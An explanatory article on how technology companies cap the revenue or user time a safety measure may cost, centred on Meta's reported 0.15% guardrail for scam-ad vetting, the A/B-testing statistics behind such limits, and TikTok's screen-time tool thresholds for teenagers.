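# Limits on how much revenue or capability a safety measure may cost inside technology companies

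## What is a cost ceiling on safety, and how is it applied?

A cost ceiling on safety is a number, fixed in advance, for the most revenue, use, computing power or product capability that a company will give up for a safety measure. A safety measure is any change to a product, an AI model or an enforcement practice that is meant to reduce harm to users or others. Examples include a filter that blocks fraudulent advertisements, a cap on how long teenagers can scroll, and a classifier that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a weapon. Even when it works, the filter turns away paying advertisers, including some honest ones that it mistakes for fraudulent ones (false positives). The cap shortens visits, and the classifier uses computing power and sometimes blocks a harmless question. The company holds back any measure that would exceed the ceiling, even if the measure would prevent a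 great deal of harm.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is one well-documented example. In late 2025, Reuters described a cache of Meta's internal documents in articles that the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints. According to one document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could cost Meta no more than 0.15% of its revenue, though Meta denies that this was a hard limit. Most of the industry calls work against fraud, abuse and harmful content "trust and safety", while Meta calls it "integrity". AI developers call the same trade-off the "alignment tax", meaning the capability lost, or the extra money or time spent, in building a safe system instead of an unsafe one.

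### Budgets, forecasts, targets and danger thresholds

Several other numbers look like cost ceilings, and public arguments about them often run the two together.

A safety team's budget covers its salaries, contractors and computers. The budget limits what the team uses, while a cost ceiling limits how much the team's work can affect the rest of the business. Five engineers on a tiny budget can write a filter that removes a tenth of a platform's advertising revenue. Reuters reported that Meta ordered safety staff to restrict their use of the company's computing resources, because virtual reality and AI were absorbing so much. That order limited resources, and it would have applied even to a filter that cost no revenue. The distinction is less clear for computing, because a safeguard that runs on every request to an AI model both adds to spending and hinders the product.

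A forecast is harder to tell from a ceiling, since the same figure can serve as either. The difference is that when enforcement costs more than a ceiling, somebody has to stop or ask for permission to go on, whereas exceeding a forecast only shows that the forecast was wrong. For example, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, but nobody had to stop work if the true share turned out to be 12%. This distinction makes Meta's reply to Reuters that its 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection important.

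Companies also set targets for reducing harm, which call for more safety work rather than limiting it. According to documents seen by Reuters, Meta's executives estimated that scams, unlawful betting and banned products brought in 10.1% of revenue in 2024, and they planned to lower that share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. In Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication for insurers, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone also described a global baseline and "aggressive targets" for countries with the most scam activity. A company can have both a target and a ceiling, and if it reaches the ceiling first, it misses the target. A slow target may well reflect worry about revenue (one Meta document from 2025 records that worry about abrupt reductions), but a team can reduce harm faster than the target requires without breaking a rule.

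Finally, a danger threshold limits the harm itself. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta researchers on product testing, borrows the idea from early drug trials, where doctors raise the dose only as far as an acceptable level of toxicity. AI developers set such thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on the safeguards that must be in place before they train or release models with dangerous abilities. A product that crosses a danger threshold stays off the market, whereas a cost ceiling rules out the safety measure instead.

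According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or more. This figure is a threshold of certainty and belongs to none of the categories above. It does interact with ceilings, because a lower threshold catches more fraud but also blocks more honest advertisers and loses more revenue. A team under a ceiling therefore has a reason to keep the threshold high.

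### How a company measures what a safeguard costs

Revenue varies with seasons, news and the economy by far more than a tenth of a percent, so comparing the months before and after a launch reveals little about its effect. Platforms instead use A/B tests, in which the company gives a change to one random group of users and withholds it from another. Because chance alone decides who is in each group, a difference between the groups beyond ordinary noise is caused by the change. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* recommends starting with perhaps 1% of traffic, then 5%, then 10%, so that a bad change hurts few people before anyone notices.

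Each test measures many things. A platform bases its decisions on a few core metrics, such as daily active users, retention and time spent, and Microsoft's team advises computing a core set for every experiment in a product, whichever feature the experiment concerns. Some of these serve as guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen by more than a set amount, whatever else it improves. The music service Spotify has published its version in detail in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024). The paper gives the example of a change that is expected to increase the minutes of music people play. Music minutes are the success metric, and podcast minutes are a guardrail, in case people play more music by listening to fewer podcasts.

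Success metrics and guardrails are not specific to safety work, and a guardrail can protect users as easily as it protects income. The textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* describes a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a simple change raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly hurting key measures of user experience. Revenue was the success metric in that test, and user experience was the guardrail. A cost ceiling on safety reverses these roles, so that success is measured by a reduction in scams and revenue becomes the guardrail.

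### One launch decision, step by step

A hypothetical platform plans to test a new filter for scam advertisements. Before the test, the company states that the filter may cost at most 0.15% of revenue. It then turns the filter on for a random group of users. After four weeks, the platform has earned $10.00 per user without the filter and $9.99 per user with it, so the estimated loss is 0.10%.

Repeating the test for another four weeks with different users would have given a slightly different estimate, so the analysts attach a margin of error, say 0.08 percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence level. The true loss is plausibly anywhere between 0.02% and 0.18%.

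Now the company compares the result with the limit, and the outcome depends on which number it compares. Under a *non-inferiority rule*, a change passes only if the upper end of the estimated loss lies below the limit. With an estimate L, a standard error s and a limit c, the condition is

L + 1.96 × s < c

and the filter fails, since 0.18 is more than 0.15, although the estimate of 0.10 is comfortably below the limit. The starting assumption of the test is that the change does unacceptable damage, and the data have to overturn it. In Spotify's full rule a change ships only if at least one success metric has clearly improved, every guardrail metric has passed its non-inferiority test, no metric has significantly worsened and no check on the quality of the experiment has failed.

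The company can drop the failed filter, redesign it and test again, or collect more data. A redesigned filter could perhaps act only on the most obvious scams. If the company collects more data and the estimate stays at 0.10%, the margin of error has to shrink from 0.08 to below 0.05 percentage points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this takes more than two and a half times as many users.

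Alcain and colleagues write that practitioners often abandon non-inferiority tests because the small margins require very large samples. Instead, they check whether the confidence interval contains zero and, if it does, treat the change as harmless. But a small, noisy test produces a wide interval, which nearly always contains zero. Three invented results, judged against the same 0.15% limit, show how far the two rules diverge.

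| Estimated loss | Plausible range | Is the estimate below the limit? | Does the range contain zero? | Is the upper end below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% ± 0.08 | 0.02% to 0.18% | Yes: pass | No: fail | No: fail |
| 0.10% ± 0.12 | −0.02% to 0.22% | Yes: pass | Yes: pass | No: fail |
| 0.03% ± 0.01 | 0.02% to 0.04% | Yes: pass | No: fail | Yes: pass |

The zero rule passes the sloppy test in the second row and fails the careful one in the third, where the loss is real but trivial. Alcain and colleagues propose using expected loss instead, which is the probability that a change does damage multiplied by the average size of the damage if it does. The expected loss for the first two rows is about 0.10%, so a company that set its 0.15% limit on expected loss would launch the filter that the non-inferiority rule rejects. They tried the method on 17 past decisions at Meta about changes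 such as code migrations, of which an expert committee had launched 14 and blocked three. A limit of 1% on expected loss reproduced all 17 decisions, which is encouraging but rests on only three refusals. They say that setting such a limit makes an organisation declare how much metric loss it will accept in exchange for faster engineering. If the organisation accepts the loss in exchange for less fraud instead, the limit is a cost ceiling on safety.

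The choice between these rules matters more for safeguards than for ordinary features. Under non-inferiority, an inconclusive test counts against the change. That protects users when the change is a new way to make money and the guardrail is a measure of harm to users, but it protects revenue when the change is a scam filter and the guardrail is revenue. Adding guardrails makes this worse, because a change must pass all of them. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that a harmless change with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails has less than an 11% chance of passing all ten, unless the company enlarges the test to compensate.

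### Where the number comes from, and how hard it is

Medicine, where non-inferiority tests come from, has rules for choosing the margin. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment* explains that American and European regulators ask for two margins and apply the narrower. One typically preserves at least half of the older drug's effect, and the other is based on the smallest clinically important difference. The paper also notes a temptation to set wide margins because they make trials cheaper. Technology companies have no such outside rules. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), on the rental platform's testing system, calls the escalation threshold and the related precision setting "arbitrary constants", to be tuned to balance protecting metrics with developing quickly.

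When a proposed change at Airbnb breaches a guardrail, the affected teams review it. The system flagged about 25 experiments each month, and the company eventually stopped around five of them. For especially sensitive metrics, including revenue, Airbnb could escalate any statistically significant drop, however small.

In *AgentX* (2026), engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, describe an automated system in which each line of business has its own core metrics and veto thresholds. Severe deterioration blocks a change outright. Moderate deterioration sends it to human reviewers, who can grant an exception if the gain is large enough. The system also weighs several business objectives in a combined score so that one bad figure does not rule out a change by itself. This flexibility would help a safety measure only if the score gave some weight to harm avoided. *Decision Support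 for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) uses a simpler rule for advertising policies, requiring each to keep at least 97% of a value measure that counts clicks plus ten times conversions. It compares the calculated figure directly with the limit, with no allowance for error.

A "limit" may mean anything from an automatic veto to a request for a meeting, and readers can't tell which from a document that gives only the number.

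### One change at a time, or all together

Suppose the invented platform develops twenty safety measures in a year, and each truly costs 0.1% of revenue. If the 0.15% limit applies to each measure separately and the tests are precise enough, all twenty launch, and together they cost

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 1.98%

or about 2% of revenue. If the limit applies to the twenty together, the second measure already breaks it. The same figure is thirteen times stricter in one reading than in the other.

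Adding up the losses gives almost the same answer, 2.0%. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) confirms that addition is standard practice for effects this small. It also reports that companies estimate the combined effect of product changes, for example by business unit per year, to decide where to invest. A company that wanted a cumulative ceiling would therefore already have much of the accounting in place.

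Limiting the loss from each change doesn't limit the total loss from many changes, a problem known in medicine as "bio-creep". *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, describes how drug B can pass as not much worse than drug A, and drug C as not much worse than B, until much of the original benefit is gone without any trial having detected it. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. A measure whose true loss is exactly at the limit has a 2.5% chance of passing the non-inferiority rule above by luck; a team that tests ten such variants has about a 22% chance that at least one passes. Those that pass are disproportionately the lucky ones, so their recorded losses understate the real ones, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. To check the true total, some platforms withhold launched changes from a group of users, called a holdout group, for a long time. *Evaluating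 Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) instead uses past experiments to estimate what the combined effect would have been if a given rule had decided them all.

Under a cumulative limit, safety measures compete for one allowance, so weaker measures may use it up before a better one is proposed. The limit's effect also depends on whether it counts losses from earlier periods, since a filter keeps costing money after the year it launches. If a limit of 0.15% covers only *new* losses in each half-year, a team that uses its full allowance for five years will have reduced revenue by about 1.5%. If earlier losses also count, the team will have no allowance left after the first six months.

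### How far to trust the evidence

Companies seldom publish their ceilings, so the evidence comes from sources of varying quality. Leaked documents are the most direct, because employees wrote them at the time for colleagues, not to persuade the public. But leaks are selective, and outsiders cannot see whether another memo reversed the one they are reading. Stone objected that the Reuters documents "present a selective view" and said the 10.1% estimate was too high because it included many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a better figure. A number in a leaked document is strong evidence of a ceiling when another document shows that somebody stopped a measure because of it. Otherwise, the number may have been a forecast. Conversely, Meta shelved anti-scam measures that had done well in internal tests, according to a document described in a Reuters story that the Pulitzer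 Prizes reprinted, but Reuters reports no numerical limit behind the decision.

Specific denials from a company are worth taking seriously because they are on the record and come from people with full access to its information, but company statements are also advocacy. Stone told Reuters that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, which does not show how many scams remained. Disclosures to investors deserve more weight, because securities law punishes misleading ones. Meta has told investors that its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue" and that the future effect may be material. This confirms that enforcement costs Meta money, but does not establish whether anyone capped the cost.

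A court complaint presents one side's argument, with quotations chosen to support it. The exhibits and sworn testimony behind it are better evidence because the other side can challenge them and witnesses risk penalties for lying. However, redactions often remove the figures at issue.

Published papers are the most reliable guide to method, because any reader can check the mathematics. They show less about practice. Employees write them, usually with their employer's approval, and Alcain and colleagues anonymise their experiments and do not name the metric. The examples in this literature, which are music minutes, page speed and software migrations, establish that large platforms have the tools to enforce a limit of a tenth of a percent and that some do so for ordinary product changes. Only a company's internal records, or people who have seen them, can establish whether it has applied those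 tools to its own safeguards.

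## What did Meta's 0.15 percent limit cover?

Meta's limit applied to the team vetting suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025. According to a February 2025 document described by Reuters, the team's actions could cost Meta no more than 0.15% of its total revenue for that period. Meta took in about $90 billion in those six months, so the limit was roughly $135 million. "Let's be cautious," the manager overseeing the work wrote. "We have specific revenue guardrails."

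The manager noted that the allowance included both scam advertisements and "benign" ones that the team blocked by mistake. Lost revenue therefore counted equally against the allowance whether it came from a fraudster or an honest business. If all advertisers spent the same amount and the team banned only those who were 95% likely to be fraudsters, using the whole $135 million would remove about $128 million of fraudulent revenue and $7 million of honest revenue. If the team instead banned advertisers who were 70% likely to be fraudsters, the same allowance would remove about $95 million of fraudulent revenue and $40 million of honest revenue.

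Meta estimated that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those falsely claiming to represent a brand or public figure. The limit was about 4% of that sum, or one week's earnings from those ads.

Fortune (2025) described the guardrail as the maximum revenue Meta was willing to give up to crack down on suspicious ads. Reuters reported a narrower limit that applied to one team. Other parts of Meta also worked on scams, including the people who run its ad auctions, and the manager's use of the plural "guardrails" may mean that other teams had their own limits. It is also unclear whether Meta counted all the revenue from blocked ads or only the net loss after other ads filled the space. Counting only the net loss would make the limit much looser.

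A limit on lost revenue has little bearing on the scams that Meta calls "organic", such as hoax dating profiles and fraudulent classified ads that are free to post, because Meta loses no ad sales by removing them. Meta's staff estimated in late 2024 that users faced 22 billion of these attempts a day, on top of 15 billion showings of scam ads. In 2023, staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports that users filed each week about fraudsters messaging them. Layoffs and rationed computing power probably explain more of that neglect than any revenue limit does.

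### A ceiling or a forecast?

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. His explanation of where the number came from is plausible, because a company that plans to block more advertisers has to allow for the lost income in its financial plans. Finance staff may simply have written down what they expected the planned enforcement to cost.

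The manager's words are harder to explain if the figure was a forecast, because a forecast doesn't require caution and a guardrail in product testing is a limit. However, the phrase "wasn't allowed" is from Reuters' paraphrase. Reuters printed short quotations from the document, and none includes an explicit consequence for exceeding the figure.

Both accounts could be true. Finance staff could have projected a loss of 0.15%, and managers could then have told the team to stay within that amount. Stone denied that there was a *hard* limit, but there could still have been a soft one, which a team may exceed if somebody senior agrees.

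A record of what happened when the team reached 0.15% would be the best evidence, but Reuters reports no such occasion. It does report that in 2025 Meta removed four fraudulent ad campaigns that had together brought in $67 million a month. Two months of that revenue would have equalled the entire allowance. Reuters does not say when the campaigns were removed or which team removed them, so the removals may have fallen outside the limit. But if the vetting team removed them early in the year, either Meta counted net losses or it let the team exceed the limit. It seems most likely that the limit was a planning figure that managers treated as a soft ceiling.

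### Bans, penalty bids and strikes

The team worked under other rules that also limited revenue losses. Under one of them, Meta bans advertisers only if its systems calculate at least a 95% probability that they are committing fraud. If those probabilities are accurate, then among 100 advertisers each with a 90% probability, Meta lets 90 fraudsters keep advertising to avoid banning ten honest companies.

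Meta charged likely scammers more for their ads, instead of banning them, when its estimate of the odds of fraud fell below the threshold for a ban. Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram bid for each ad space in an automated auction. Before the bidding, Meta's systems estimate the odds that each advertiser is committing fraud. Under a policy Meta introduced in 2024, suspected scammers have to pay more to win, a surcharge that Meta's documents call a "penalty bid".

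A simplified auction with invented prices shows how the penalty affects revenue. An honest shop bids $5, a suspected scammer bids $8, and the winner pays just enough to beat the other bid. Without a penalty, the scammer wins and pays $5. If Meta counts a suspect's bid at half its value, the $8 bid counts as $4, so the shop wins and pays $4. The scam ad does not run, and Meta earns $1 less. But a scammer who bids $12 still wins, because that bid counts as $6. The scammer has to pay $10, because half of $10 matches the shop's $5, and Meta earns twice what it would earn from the ad without the penalty.

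Reuters described the financial effect as mixed, since Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each one. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. If so, penalty bids reduce Meta's revenue only slightly, which suits a team that is allowed to lose little. But they are weakest against the scammers who take the most from each victim, because those scammers can best afford the surcharge.

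Meta applied the surcharge even to some very large accounts. In 2024 it found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 biggest advertisers worldwide, broke its rules against deceptive practices, so it charged the company more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze, but did not say when.

Meta also gave big spenders more chances. According to the documents, it blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. This leniency protected the accounts whose closure would have cost Meta the most revenue, though some of the difference might be justified because advertisers with more ads attract more mistaken flags.

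### Fines against revenue

Meta's staff also compared the revenue from scam ads with the likely penalties for running them. One document describes regulatory fines as certain and puts them at up to $1 billion. According to another, from November 2024, the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from the legally riskier scam ads almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads." At that rate, Meta would earn enough from these ads in about 52 days to pay a $1 billion fine.

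The November document also records that Meta's leadership decided to act only in response to impending regulation, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more thoroughly. Stone denied that this was company policy, but Meta's conduct in Taiwan is consistent with the document. Regulators there threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran, and staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan. Meta then rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline.

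Besides the $1 billion, Meta considered the possible cost of new rules in Europe and Britain that would make it liable for users' losses to scams. Another internal analysis put that cost at up to $9.3 billion. In 2025 Meta gave its handling of scams the highest possible score in an internal ranking of regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks. So the documents show that Meta took the legal danger seriously but expected to be able to afford the fines themselves.

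### Could Meta reach its own target under the limit?

In October 2024, executives presented Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with what they called a moderate approach to scam enforcement. It focused on countries where Meta feared regulators would act soon, and it avoided a rapid crackdown. After the meeting, executives settled on the reduction targets. The first was to cut banned ads' share of revenue from 10.1% to 7.3% during 2025.

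Reuters does not report that anyone at Meta compared this target with the 0.15% limit, so the arithmetic here is an inference from the published figures. Suppose that Meta earns $100 and that $10.10 of it comes from banned ads. If Meta removes x dollars of banned ads and nothing replaces them, both the banned revenue and the total fall by x. To reach the target,

(10.1 − x) / (100 − x) = 0.073

which gives x ≈ 3.02. Removal alone would therefore cost about 3% of revenue, or twenty times the limit. Even if the team received a fresh allowance of 0.15% for the second half of 2025, the two allowances together would cover only a tenth of the cost.

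If the team bans advertisers at a steady pace from January to June, the average revenue loss over the period is half the loss at the end of June. The team could then have cut revenue by 0.30% by the end of June while losing only 0.15% over the six months. Doing this twice would still cover only a fifth of the required reduction.

Replacement ads could close much more of the gap. When Meta blocks an ad, the space goes to the next bidder, usually at a lower price. If legitimate ads recover a fraction r of the revenue that Meta removes, the total falls by only (1 − r)x, and the same target gives these costs:

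| Share of removed revenue that legitimate ads replace | Banned revenue Meta must remove (% of total revenue) | Net cost (% of total revenue) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| 50% | 2.91 | 1.45 |
| 80% | 2.84 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 2.82 | 0.28 |
| 95% | 2.81 | 0.14 |

Legitimate ads would have to replace about 95% of the removed revenue for the whole reduction to fit within one allowance, or about 89% to fit within two. That would be difficult because removing bidders from an auction also lowers the price the remaining bidders pay. If another scammer takes the space instead, Meta recovers its revenue but makes no progress towards the target.

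Revenue growth also helps Meta reach the target, because the target is a share of total revenue. Meta's revenue was $164.5 billion in 2024 and more than $200 billion in 2025. If revenue from banned ads had stayed at its 2024 level of about $16.6 billion while the rest of the business grew, its share would have fallen from 10.1% to about 8.3%, nearly two thirds of the way to the 7.3% target. To reach 7.3% of $200 billion, Meta would have had to cut revenue from banned ads by only about $2 billion.

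But scam ads tend to grow with a platform unless they are held back. If revenue from them had grown as fast as the rest of Meta's revenue, it would have reached about $20 billion in 2025, and meeting the target would have meant giving up more than $5 billion of that. An A/B test would measure this larger loss, minus any revenue from replacement ads, because users in the control group would still see the extra scam ads. Growth therefore makes the target easier to reach but doesn't necessarily reduce the measured loss that counts against a team's revenue limit.

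The later targets require less. *Meta's ad revenue gains 26%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta's ad revenue rose 26% to $63.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If total revenue grows at that pace for a year, Meta can reduce the share that comes from banned ads from 7.3% to its 2026 target of 6% while its revenue from those ads rises by about 3.5%. The step to 5.8% in 2027 would allow a larger rise at a similar growth rate.

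The target and the limit could also be reconciled innocently. Teams not covered by the guardrail could have contributed, and Meta could have revised its starting estimate, which Stone called "rough and overly-inclusive". If many of the ads in the 10.1% were legitimate, correcting the estimate would lower the share without removing any ads. But the estimate may also have missed some fraud. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 scam examples in 2024, its staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest, which included promotions for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

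### The crackdown in China

Meta had shown with its Chinese advertisers that it could reduce scam ads much faster than its global target required. The Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Those companies paid Meta $18.4 billion in 2024, about 11% of its revenue. Meta calculated that 19% of this money, more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta set up an anti-fraud team, and in the second half of 2024 the share fell to 9%.

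Late that year the team was asked to pause its work because of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to a document. Meta then disbanded the team. It also lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies to "unlock" revenue. By the middle of 2025 the share of banned ads had climbed back to about 16%.

Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its disbanding. According to Stone, Zuckerberg had told the teams working on scams to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. Reuters could not establish what Zuckerberg had said or what the pivot involved. Meta did reimpose the freeze on new agencies in late 2024, after finding that half of the ad revenue from newly verified agencies, which ran at $240 million a year, came from ads that broke its rules.

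Still, a redoubling of effort in China is hard to reconcile with what managers wrote in February 2025, the same month as the guardrail document. They gave up on making Chinese ads as clean as those from elsewhere and chose only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said Meta did this to focus resources on the highest-risk harms worldwide. That may be part of the reason, but it does not explain readmitting agencies to bring in revenue.

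The crackdown would have exceeded a limit like the one Meta set a few months later, unless other ads replaced most of the lost revenue. Cutting banned ads from 19% to 9% of Chinese revenue by removal alone would reduce that revenue by about 11%. At the 2024 level, that is roughly $1 billion per half-year, more than seven times the $135 million allowance. This is also an inference, and Reuters does not report that Meta applied the limit to the China team.

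Revenue came up directly in a smaller decision in May 2025. Staff had found that a group of 800 Chinese advertising accounts had generated $28 million in banned ads in a single month. More than 75% of the spending came through accounts with special protection. Meta sells most of its Chinese ads through 11 large agencies and pays them a commission of roughly 10%. When its automated systems flag these agencies' ads, Meta leaves them running until a human reviews them, which can take days or never happen.

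One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement team instead proposed closing a small portion of the accounts, which human reviewers had found ran overwhelmingly banned ads. These accounts brought in $2.8 million a month from harmful ads, a tenth of the total. Safety staff still wanted to confirm that the colleagues responsible for ad growth would not object.

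Meta told Reuters that these figures were not final and that it removed many dozens of accounts, but did not supply new figures. The staff doubted that the closures would have a lasting effect because the advertisers could switch to other accounts, and they concluded that "it's likely the revenue will return."

Over six months, $28 million a month comes to $168 million, which is more than the vetting team's worldwide allowance. Reuters does not mention the 0.15% limit in its account of the exchange, though exceeding it could explain the refusal. The smaller sum, $2.8 million a month, is about 0.02% of Meta's revenue and far below the limit, yet the staff still wanted to check with the growth team. They should not have needed to if they could spend the allowance as they saw fit. In this case, an informal veto seems to have constrained them more tightly than the written limit did.

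### What verifying every advertiser would cost

The most expensive safeguard in the documents is universal verification, an identity check that every advertiser must pass before running ads. *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a Reuters story in Interaksyon, reports Meta's internal estimate that the system would cost roughly $2 billion to put in place. Meta also estimated that it could lose up to 4.8% of its total revenue by blocking advertisers who remained unverified. That is about $7.9 billion a year, based on 2024 revenue, and 32 times the vetting team's 0.15% limit.

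The 4.8% is the upper end of a forecast, and it implies that most unverified advertisers would pass the check or be replaced by others. Verified sources brought in 55% of Meta's ad revenue in 2024, so the company expected to lose at most about a ninth of the remaining 45%. To a lesser extent, managers also feared that free or compulsory checks would reduce sales of the verification badge, which Meta sells to businesses with customer support for up to $349.99 a month.

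Meta had evidence that verification works. In its own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, where the law requires verification, scam ads fell immediately by as much as 29%. A cut of that size in all banned revenue would take the share from 10.1% to about 7.2%, just past the target for 2025. This comparison is rough, since the 29% refers to scam ads in two small markets and the 10.1% also includes gambling and banned goods. Taiwan's government reports much larger reductions, of 96% in investment scam ads and 94% in impersonation, but these weren't due to verification alone, because it also introduced its own AI system to scan ads and a portal for reporting fraud.

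The results from Taiwan are also a poor guide to the rest of the world. When Meta stopped showing an unverified advertiser's ads there, its systems showed them more often in other countries, and much of the lost revenue came back. Staff noted that the harm moved too, and concluded that Meta would mostly be relocating scams unless it enforced verification globally. A trial in one country therefore understates what worldwide verification would cost Meta and overstates how much fraud the trial prevents overall.

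According to the documents, Meta could have introduced verification in any of its markets in under six weeks. Policy staff planned to announce a commitment to verify all advertisers in the first half of 2025, but postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. The documents do not explain why, but they describe a "reactive only" stance, under which Meta would accept universal verification only where lawmakers required it. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation and said that verification is "not a silver bullet".

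No source connects this decision to the 0.15% guardrail, and it would have been odd to settle so large a question with a limit on one team. The documents show that executives had a forecast of the cost and chose not to pay it.

### What Meta has changed since

In March 2026 Meta partly reversed that decision. Meta (2026) said it was expanding verification so that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. When reporters asked why the goal was not 100%, the company said verification works best within a "multi-layered, risk-based approach", according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*.

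This goal goes well beyond what a 0.15% allowance would suggest, although nobody outside Meta knows how much revenue expanding verification has cost. The 26% growth in ad revenue that Rijo reported shows that Meta could expand verification and still grow quickly, but revenue might have grown even faster without the expansion.

Meta's 90% target measures the share of its revenue that comes from verified advertisers, whereas Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Because much of Meta's revenue comes from large companies, it could reach its target with a great many small advertisers still unverified. Verified advertisers can also be dishonest. In Taiwan, they still produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones.

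Meta has also tightened its rules for companies that buy ads on behalf of others. In *Updating Our Transparency Requirements for Ad-Buying Solutions*, Medina (2026) told them not to combine several advertisers in one account unless they meet Meta's requirements or have its written approval. Another transparency rule takes effect in February 2027. Medina described the update as a clarification reflecting feedback from advertisers. Keeping advertisers in separate accounts could still make it harder to hide scammers behind an agency's account, which is how the Chinese resellers hid them.

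Meta has published more about the scam ads it removes than about the money it makes from them. It says it took down over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. But that count can rise because enforcement improves or because scammers submit more ads. At a briefing in March, reporters asked David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, whether the company tracks its revenue from ads it later identifies as scams. The Record reported that he called the 10% figure misleading and did not provide another. Without an updated figure, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta met its 7.3% target.

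Santa Clara County in California challenged the guardrail when it sued Meta in May 2026. The suit alleges, among other things, that Meta used "guardrails" to block scam reduction efforts that cost too much, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Meta replied that the Reuters report behind the suit "distorts our motives", according to Fortune (2026).

The comparison between fines and revenue may also be changing. On 3 December 2026, European regulators reached a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads, and named advertiser verification as one possible remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would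 be more than $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta's staff had anticipated $1 billion in fines and estimated that the company earned $7 billion a year from high-risk scam ads.

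## How have platforms limited the user time that safety may cost?

Social media platforms earn more from advertising the longer people stay, so a company can limit how many minutes of use a safeguard may take away, just as it can limit the lost revenue. TikTok set such limits on several tools for teenagers, according to internal documents that American states have quoted in lawsuits against it. "The advertising-based business model encourages optimization for time spent in the app," its staff wrote in one document.

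### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In March 2023 TikTok announced a daily screen time limit of 60 minutes for teenagers. After an hour the app asks for a passcode, which the teenager has chosen, and entering it lets them keep watching for the rest of the day. Teenagers can also delay the passcode prompt until they have used the app for up to two hours, or turn it off.

According to paragraph 277 of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024), TikTok would accept the prompt reducing the time teenagers spent on the app each day by up to 10%, but would revisit the design if the reduction were larger. The first of the tool's three "success metrics" was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and none of the three was reducing the time teenagers spent on the app.

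Paragraph 278 reports that in TikTok's test, teenagers' average use fell with the prompt from 6,523 seconds a day (about 108.5 minutes) to 6,431 (about 107), a drop of 92 seconds, or 1.4%. That is about a seventh of the reduction TikTok was willing to accept. The state alleges that TikTok had expected a much larger effect and still did not redesign the tool. The 10% rule called for a second look if the prompt reduced use too much, but TikTok apparently had no similar rule for reviewing a prompt that had little effect.

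A strict 60-minute limit would have broken the 10% rule, because it would have reduced teenagers' average watch time to at most 60 minutes, 45% below what TikTok measured. TikTok had chosen 60 minutes because its staff found that much of the recent research recommended an hour or less for adolescents. The full 10% reduction allowed by the rule would still have left the average at about 98 minutes.

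It is less clear that the ceiling made the prompt weak. Kentucky does not describe a stronger version that was rejected because it would reduce user time too much, and the tested version stayed far below the ceiling. The rule also required designers to revisit a design, which is milder than a veto. It may have discouraged them from proposing a stop that was harder to bypass, but a passcode that teenagers set for themselves would probably have had little effect under any rule.

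TikTok spokesman Alex Haurek told NPR in October 2024 that the complaint cherry-picked quotations and took outdated documents out of context. He said TikTok had voluntarily introduced safety features, including default screen time limits. His statement did not address the 10% rule or the test result.

### The 5% limit on other screen-time tools

A stricter limit applied to a dashboard that shows people how long they have spent on TikTok. According to a staff note, Zhu Wenjia, the company's global head of research and development, proposed accepting a 5% drop in "stay time" (time in the app) among "special user groups like minors and excessive users". Retention, the share of users who keep coming back, was not to fall as a result. In paragraph 203, the Kentucky Attorney General summarises this as permission to proceed only if the effect on TikTok's core metrics was "minimal", which is the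 state's word.

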